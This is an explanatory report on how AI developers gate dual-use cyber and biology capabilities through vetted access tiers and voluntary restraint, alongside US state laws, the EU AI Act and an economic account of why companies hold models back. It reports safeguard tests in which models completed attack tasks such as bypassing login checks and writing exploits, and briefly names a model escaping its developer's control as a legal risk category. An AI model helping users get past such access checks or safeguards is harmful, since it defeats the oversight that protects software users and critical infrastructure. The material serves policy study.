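# How the AI industry governs dual-use capabilities when the law does not

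## What is industry self-governance of dual-use AI, and what does the law leave open?

Industry self-governance of dual-use AI means that companies that build AI models set and apply their own rules, without a legal duty to do so, for abilities that can be used to protect or to harm. In the most visible case, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it first needed better ways to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Until then, a chosen group of companies and software maintainers would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. No regulator had required Anthropic to hold the model back. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed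 out the same month that no government could have stopped the company from putting it on general sale.

### The basic terms

A *dual-use capability* is a model's ability that can be used for both protection and harm. Finding software flaws is the clearest example, because knowing about a hole in a bank's login page can help an engineer close it or a thief exploit it. The flaws that matter most to both are *zero-days*, which are unknown to the people who could fix them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for tight security. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used the flaw to crash it remotely.

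*Coordinated disclosure* is the custom of reporting a zero-day privately to the software's maker and publishing it only after the maker has had time to fix it. Anthropic did this with the OpenBSD flaw, which it described publicly after the maintainers had patched it. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals no details but would let Anthropic prove later what it had known in April.

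*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, a filter might recognise a request for a working attack on someone else's server and block the answer. Safeguards are much weaker in an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in January 2025. In *Beyond Training*, a study of controls on running models, Ansari (2026) found that further training by a user removes the protections inside the model. Nobody can take the weights back after release, so rules about who gets access work only while the maker still controls the model.

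### From company rule to statute

Rules for such capabilities can come from four kinds of arrangement, which differ in who writes the rule and who can punish a breach.

The loosest form of self-governance is a rule that a single company sets for itself. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview was such a rule. Anthropic wrote it, applied it, and rewrote the terms of access on its own in October 2026.

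A shared rule set by an industry body would bind several companies at once. Anthropic proposed something similar in its April announcement. It invited other AI companies to help set standards and suggested that "in the medium term" the work might belong with an independent body that has private and public members. A shared rule would appeal to a cautious company because a competitor with a looser policy can otherwise undo its caution by releasing a similar model. However, membership would be voluntary, so companies could leave.

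Under *co-regulation*, industry writes or applies the rules and a public authority can enforce them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to this. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models, developed the code with those companies and other interested parties. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Signing is voluntary, though the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and has told other companies to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

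A statute in the strict sense is a rule that a legislature writes and the state enforces, such as California's 15-day deadline for reporting a serious AI incident. But the central provision of the American state laws requires a company to write its own safety policy and follow it, which is closer to co-regulation.

None of these examples amounts to a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a full power to stop a release, called "release gate regulation". A regulator would review independent tests and decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model at all. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

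### The law in April and in December 2026

In April 2026 only one of the laws below was both in force and enforceable. By December the number had risen to two.

| Law | April 2026 | Early December 2026 | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January | In force | Demand disclosure and seek penalties; no power to stop a release |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, not in force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Demand disclosure and seek penalties; no power to stop a release on safety grounds |
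| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Not yet law | Signed in July; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Demand disclosure and, from 2028, yearly audits; seek penalties |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply, but the Commission cannot enforce them | Enforceable since 2 August | Demand information, test models, impose fines; request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US federal statute | None | None | None |

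California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which they take stronger precautions), what they do when a model may have crossed one, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they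 must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, but it may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state therefore enforces whatever standard the company currently sets for itself. No official can forbid a launch or order a company to lower a threshold that seems too high.

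A second gap affects models that find software flaws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or murder, that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Although help alone is enough for weapons, on a plain reading the definition leaves out a criminal who steers a model step by step through a break-in, however large the damage. That is a large omission, because the main danger of a model that finds software flaws is that a skilled attacker might use it. The RAISE Act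 has the same definition.

California's legislators stopped at requiring disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, explains this choice by what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which regulating too early may entrench bad policy but waiting too long leaves people exposed. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to publish the evidence so that public bodies can check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

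Just Security accepted that Anthropic's choice looked reasonable but objected that the next company's might not. It proposed a power to pause a deployment before it happens, tied to a threshold of harm like the one in SB 53. The objection seems right about decisions like the one in April. Published evidence can inform a later law, but if a company discloses a grave risk and launches anyway, a California official who reads the report has no power to pause the launch.

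New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law closely but is stricter in places: companies have 72 hours to report an incident, penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation.

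One section of the act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, so the section does not make release depend on whether the model is safe. A company that operates without a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any fees it owes. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue at which the section starts to apply.

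The third state law, in Illinois, is the first to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

In the **European Union**, the European Commission can act against the model itself. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them. Makers of the most capable models must also reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks with a significant effect on the EU market or on society as a whole. The Commission could not enforce these requirements until 2 August 2026, after Anthropic made its April decision. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it,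 and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The strongest measure is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, under which the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

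So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described an open letter urging EU leaders to see the process through to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Christoph called the unit that oversees the riskiest models small and said qualified independent evaluators were in even shorter supply.

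Even at full strength, these rules would not require a company to get approval before launching a model. Just Security noted that neither the Act nor the code specifies how much a company must reduce a risk or how. A recall would also do little about an open-weight model, since the Commission cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

The American state laws and the European one share a weakness because they all identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. The European presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Ansari points out that a developer can also make a model more capable by using more computing when it runs, for instance by letting it try a problem many times. A result that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might then take only 10²⁴,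 which is below all these thresholds.

**The US federal level.** Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but the Trump administration rescinded it. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again with priority over state law. Because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, an act that overrode state laws without creating a federal blocking power could leave less binding law than there is now. Since June 2026, the executive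 branch has intervened in access decisions without a statute.

The law therefore regulates these decisions only in part, and some more than others. If a company offered a model like Mythos Preview to everyone today, California would require it to publish a report, and the company would break that state's law only if it misstated the risks or its own framework ruled out the launch. The European Commission could investigate and eventually press the company to withdraw the model. If the company gave access only to a chosen group, as Anthropic did, California would in most cases still treat this as deployment, and the report would have to list any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 93 do not specify which banks, hospitals or foreign governments belong in the group, or give those the company turns away a right to request a review.

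## How do companies grant vetted access to models that can attack software?

Companies grant vetted access either by choosing the users themselves or by publishing conditions and letting users apply. Anthropic chose the users in April 2026 but had largely switched to applications by October. OpenAI has taken applications since February 2026 but keeps its most permissive models for a smaller group. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new centre of power, because the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

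### Project Glasswing

Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing and counted itself among the 12 launch partners. The other 11 were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google, which builds AI models that compete with Anthropic's, used Mythos Preview and also offered it to other members through its cloud service. Anthropic gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

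Members could use the model on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points. Because penetration testing requires attacking a system, members received offensive as well as defensive abilities.

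Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover most of the early use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). It also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. Members were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Maintainers of open-source software could apply to join through a separate programme, but the announcement included no such route for banks or hospitals.

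On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

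This time Anthropic explained its choices, writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours suppliers over the organisations they supply. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals might meet it, but a single hospital almost certainly would not.

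An organisation left off the list cannot tell whether it failed to meet the criterion, because Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimates and the word "most" leaves room for partners that it chose for other reasons. The figure also measures how badly an organisation needs protection, not whether Anthropic can trust it with the model. To establish that trust, Anthropic required every new partner to meet its security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list them.

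Anthropic expected to admit more than 200 members. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which is too many for any company to pick by hand.

### How one model can have several levels of access

A company can sell the same model to different groups of users with different safeguards, instead of building a separate model for each group. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it explained in *Made with Fable 5.1* that they were the same model. Anyone could buy Fable 5.1 and use it to find software flaws. If a user asked it to write an *exploit* (working code that takes advantage of a flaw), the safeguards passed the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models, which have their own restrictions. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was available only to vetted users.

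OpenAI can lower its filters for an approved user, but it has to train another version of a model to change what the model has learned to refuse.

For the riskiest requests, the models' trained refusals matter far more than the filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the company's models would help with tasks such as bypassing a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with the filters on and 2.0 percent with the access the company gives ordinary approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security specialists, completed 95.0 percent. The test used advanced attack tasks, so the results are weak evidence about routine defensive work, where lowering the filters may help much more. But they show that lower-level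 approval gives users very little of what an attacker would want most.

Companies can also let customers benefit from a model without direct access to it. In August 2026 Anthropic began running its code scanner, Claude Security, on Mythos 5, a model that a US government order had forced it to suspend in June. Customers point the scanner at their own code and get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm, and that the risk is much lower if users receive only a patch or an alert. Anthropic could therefore offer the scanner to all customers on its Enterprise plan. The list of flaws could still help someone who scans code in order to attack it.

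### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic was vetting users before Mythos existed. In 2025 it manually checked the users it exempted from some of its output filters, looking at whether the organisation was legitimate and followed company policy, and how well it protected information. The Cyber Verification Program later offered security professionals a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced it with three access tiers and added Mythos models to all of them.

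| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
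| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The lowest tier is a large change from April. A volunteer who maintains open-source software, or a *bug bounty hunter* (someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards), can now apply on an ordinary paid plan and hope to use a Mythos model within days. The safeguards at this tier are tighter, but the model is the same one a bank's attack team uses. It is also about two-thirds cheaper than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

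Individuals applying to Anthropic prove their identity with a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and Anthropic may ask them to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the further proof that each kind of applicant needs for Red Team Access. A company with its own *red team*, a group that simulates attacks to test the company's defences, must document its security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a bug bounty programme that has paid rewards for at least 12 months. It must also name the team's leader, give the team's approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show that the team is competent through certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

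**Security controls.** A stolen account would give a thief the same help as its owner, so the requirements rise with the tier. Defense Access requires a second sign-in factor besides a password, and new API keys (the credentials that programs use to reach a model) every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second factor must also resist phishing, as a hardware security key does, and long-lived API keys will no longer work. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also use company accounts on devices it controls, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide sign-in and malware protection on every device.

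Applicants attest to these controls, so Anthropic initially relies on their word. Its software later enforces some of them. A workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. However, the software cannot confirm that a background check took place.

Specialized Access is the top tier, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Power companies do not qualify automatically, and Anthropic expects most of them to need only Defense Access. The organisations that Anthropic chose in spring for Project Glasswing moved into the top tier without needing a new approval for current models, whereas new applicants must pass the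 joint review.

**Bans and monitoring.** No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. To detect misuse, Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. By default, its staff can also review conversations that automated checks flag. Some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid retention when they work on their own systems. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that keeps the data in the customer's cloud storage and leaves human review to the customer unless the two agree otherwise. This would protect trade secrets better, but the first person to review a suspicious conversation may then work for the organisation that might be misusing the model.

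**Refusal and removal.** According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may reject an applicant if its main business is not cyber defence or if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities to another use, and whether the law where the applicant operates could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant keeps any lower tier it qualifies for and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw approved access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

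### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which a programmer and an intruder would word the same way. OpenAI therefore decided to consider the user's identity. People who verified their identity would get fewer refusals, and researchers who needed more access could ask to join an invite-only programme. Approved users were still not allowed to steal data, create or deploy malicious software, or test systems without authorisation.

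On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would extend its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Instead of choosing users by hand, it preferred clear criteria and identity checks that it could automate over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this wider access with Anthropic's much shorter list of users.

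The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in the same announcement. It refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code, but at first OpenAI gave it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had joined its wider programme. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners of Project Glasswing.

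OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows what each level of access unlocked, using a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit, either a filter stopped the request or the model offered something harmless, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a user with Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialists, built a tool to attack the live address and tested it successfully on a local server.

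OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a set of security products, the same month. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called it more open than Mythos but still carefully gated. Since August, Daybreak has had two access tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking repairs. Daybreak Red is for penetration tests and exploit development. Individuals cannot apply for it, although a few have access as exceptions.

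Approval for a tier does not cover every model in it. OpenAI requires Red organisations to get further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialist model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the latest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where its users face the same safeguards as the general public. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default, so approved users must switch them on for their work.

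An individual applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must register two secure ways to sign in, including at least one physical security key, give up password sign-in, and then go through an identity check. For an organisation, an administrator submits an application describing its security work, its planned tasks and the account it will use. Neither completing all the steps nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval.

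OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria that the company promised in April. Two reviewers would reach roughly the same answer when checking a passport, but they could easily disagree about how much a small consultancy strengthens the ecosystem.

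OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse and that it relies on them together with its other safeguards. The programme has nonetheless grown well beyond the size of Project Glasswing. OpenAI has counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations.

### How a five-person firm would apply

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm has five employees and has been in business for three years. It breaks into local companies' websites and office networks, with their permission, then tells them what to fix. It belongs to no professional body and has never received public credit for finding a flaw.

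The firm needs Red Team Access from Anthropic, and it must apply through an Enterprise or API account because the cheaper plans include only Defense Access. An administrator submits the firm's registration details and verifies their own identity. A testing firm can normally qualify with a single proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of software flaws) or an accreditation from a body like CREST. This firm has none, so it uses the route for smaller firms. It shows that it registered at least a year ago and advertises testing services, and it provides a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed. At least two of its five staff must be testers with certificates in offensive security.

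The security controls could be harder to meet. A consultancy whose testers use their own laptops would have to buy company devices, restrict their network traffic and pay for background checks before it could truthfully sign the declaration. If it already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest.

Approval would let the firm write exploits with Mythos 5.2, but only for its own systems. The firm's whole business is client work, which requires a second application. The firm would register a "managed service", in which its own staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report that the staff have reviewed. It would also name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week, and can remove the firm from the programme if it starts client work before getting an answer.

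The firm might still not get access. Anthropic might not accept the client reference, or might hesitate because most of the firm's customers are police forces. If a power company hired the firm to test an electricity grid's controls, the work would fall under Specialized Access, and the US government would take part in the review.

At OpenAI, the firm would apply for Daybreak Red as a business, describing its staff, abilities and planned work. OpenAI would judge the application as a whole, which could help a skilled firm without certificates but makes the decision harder for the firm to predict. Approval would give it GPT-5.6 Cyber, and it could then ask separately for GPT-6 Cyber. If OpenAI refused, the testers could still apply individually for Daybreak Blue, but that tier does not cover penetration tests.

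OpenAI's rules are difficult to apply to a penetration-testing firm's client work. They allow Daybreak to be used on systems the user does not own if the user has explicit permission to test them, which a penetration tester normally has in writing. But they also restrict Daybreak to internal use and forbid "customer-facing workflows". A cautious firm would want OpenAI to confirm in writing that an authorised test for a paying client is acceptable.

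OpenAI opened a separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program in June for products and services aimed at customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Firms register their interest, and OpenAI contacts those it considers a good fit. These firms then build their services with help from OpenAI's engineers. A company with five employees may struggle to get OpenAI's attention when other candidates have thousands of customers.

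| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Invited list from April 2026; application in three tiers since October | Application since February 2026; separate approval for the newest specialist model |
| Proof of competence | Published list of accepted evidence for Red Team Access | Description of the applicant's abilities and plans, which OpenAI weighs as a whole |
| Who checks | Online identity check, then Anthropic's review; the US government joins in for the top tier | Automated identity check for individuals; OpenAI reviews requests before it enables access |
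| Monitoring | Data retention and human review of automated flags, by default | Automated monitoring; approval does not exempt a user from data retention |
| Work for clients | A separate approval for each service or product | Partner programme for customer-facing services |
| Removal | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach | Use outside the approved scope breaks the terms; individuals had to adopt security keys by 1 October to keep access |

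The two systems have become more similar since April. Both now let individuals apply for access for defensive work and reserve attack tools for organisations. Anthropic began with the more closed system but now gives professional testers the more predictable rules, at least below its top tier.

### Access to biology models

Both companies apply the same method to biology, where a model that helps design a medicine might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a firm with Anthropic's highest tier of cybersecurity access is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

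Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The generally available Fable 5.1 answers elementary questions about biology and medicine but passes research and development questions to Opus models. Approved scientists can ask Mythos these questions instead. When Anthropic enrolled the first participants in September 2026, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. It said it was working with the government to admit others.

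OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, a specialised family of models, to qualified US companies in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires applicants to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and keep the model in a secure environment that only approved staff can enter. Laboratories at US universities have their own route, in which the lead scientist applies for the whole group.

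GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for more advanced biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has given to a limited number of organisations. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, presumably because the review for Discovery access is less demanding.

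OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets separate terms for organisations that want fewer biology restrictions on its general models. Under these terms, which focus particularly on the applicant's own employees, the applicant declares whether it has a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. It must also cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims if someone uses its access in violation of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. It can also change the terms by posting a new version on its website, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme.

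## Why would a company hold back a product when no law requires it?

Vetting takes time and turns away customers who would have paid. The simplest explanation of restraint is that even a company that cares only about profit will hold back a model if it expects to lose more from its share of any resulting harm than it would earn by selling freely.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a company could earn $500 million by selling a new model to everyone, but there is a 2 percent chance that someone would use it for a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, four times the profit. But most of the damage would fall on hospitals, banks and the people who depend on them. If the company bore a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower valuation, its own expected loss would be $200 million. It would expect to come out $300 million ahead,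 so it would release the model.

It would withhold the model only if it bore more than a quarter of the harm:

*break-even share = profit ÷ (probability of harm × size of harm) = $500 million ÷ $2 billion = 25 percent*

This may be impossible for a small company. A quarter of $100 billion is $25 billion, but a company worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, whatever a court orders it to pay.

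The calculation also leaves out benefits that users do not pay for. If the model would save defenders an extra $3 billion, releasing it would benefit society on balance, but a company that bore all the harm would still withhold it. Making companies pay for every harm can therefore make them too cautious, unless they also earn something from these benefits.

A company can also sell only to a vetted group. Suppose this would bring in $350 million and reduce the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

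| | Profit | Expected harm to everyone | Company's tenth of the harm | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to everyone | $500 million | $2 billion | $200 million | $300 million |
| Sell to a vetted group | $350 million | $200 million | $20 million | $330 million |
| Sell to no one | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company now chooses vetted access, although it still bears only a tenth of the harm. It gives up $150 million to avoid $1.8 billion of expected harm, which is profitable if it bears more than a twelfth of that harm. This may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI set up access programmes in 2026 instead of shelving their models.

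### Conviction

A company's leaders may not want to cause a disaster, even if the losses would fall on other people. Even modest concern for others can affect their decision. In the example, a company that bears a tenth of the harm would refuse to sell to everyone if it counted each dollar of other people's losses as about 17 cents of its own.

Anthropic gave this kind of reason in April, when it warned that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. A company can issue such a warning without sacrificing anything, so what Anthropic gave up is better evidence of its motives.

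Anthropic gave up less than the announcement might suggest. The $100 million in free credits was valued at Anthropic's own prices, and the service presumably cost less to supply. Anthropic also said that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of the same class at scale, so it was only delaying much of the revenue. By September it was selling such a model, Fable 5.1, to everyone, with safeguards.

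Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve many more customers. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026), a newsletter article, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed expanding access to about 120 organisations, partly on the grounds that Anthropic could not serve them all without slowing the government's own use. If that was right, Anthropic could not have sold the model to millions of people in April, and it gave up little revenue by withholding it. The decision is still consistent with conviction, but it is weak evidence of it.

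### Liability

The law gave Anthropic much less reason to hold back. California's maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2 percent of the profit in the example. Victims of an attack could sue for negligence, but they would have to persuade a court that the company was responsible for a crime someone else chose to commit. The company could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither lawsuits nor fines.

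European fines are larger, but their effect depends on what triggers them. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU maximum of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion. If the Commission imposed that fine only after a disaster with a 2 percent probability, the expected cost would be $30 million, too little to change the decision in the example. If it reliably fined companies for launching without adequate precautions, whether or not a disaster followed, the fine would be three times the profit. The Commission could not impose such fines in April, so they cannot explain the Mythos decision, though they may affect later ones.

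### Reputation

Reputation probably matters more than liability to a company with a very high valuation. According to the same newsletter article, Anthropic was reportedly considering raising money at a valuation of more than $900 billion. If a disaster with a 2 percent probability would destroy 5 percent of that value, the expected loss is $900 million, far more than the profit in the example. The company would then have a selfish reason to withhold the model even if no victim won a case.

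AI companies also share a reputation. If one company's model helped someone shut down a power grid, customers and politicians might lose trust in every AI company, including the careful ones. This gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it can also weaken the company's own incentive to be careful. A company that gives up revenue by holding back a product could still lose the public's trust because of a rival's carelessness.

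A common standard would address this problem, which may be one reason Anthropic invited other developers to help write one. The invitation is only modest evidence of that motive, since a company sincerely worried about attacks would have issued it too.

### Forestalling regulation

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this motive. In the model, consumers who want regulation have to bear the cost of political action. If a company voluntarily gives them enough of what they want, pushing for the rest is no longer worth that cost.

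For example, suppose that a law against a factory's pollution would be worth $15 million to its neighbours, and that campaigning for the law would cost them $10 million. They campaign, because they expect to be $5 million better off. Now suppose the factory voluntarily cuts its pollution by an amount worth $6 million to them. The law would add only another $9 million, less than the campaign would cost, so the neighbours don't campaign. The factory avoids the stricter law, and the neighbours gain $6 million instead of $5 million.

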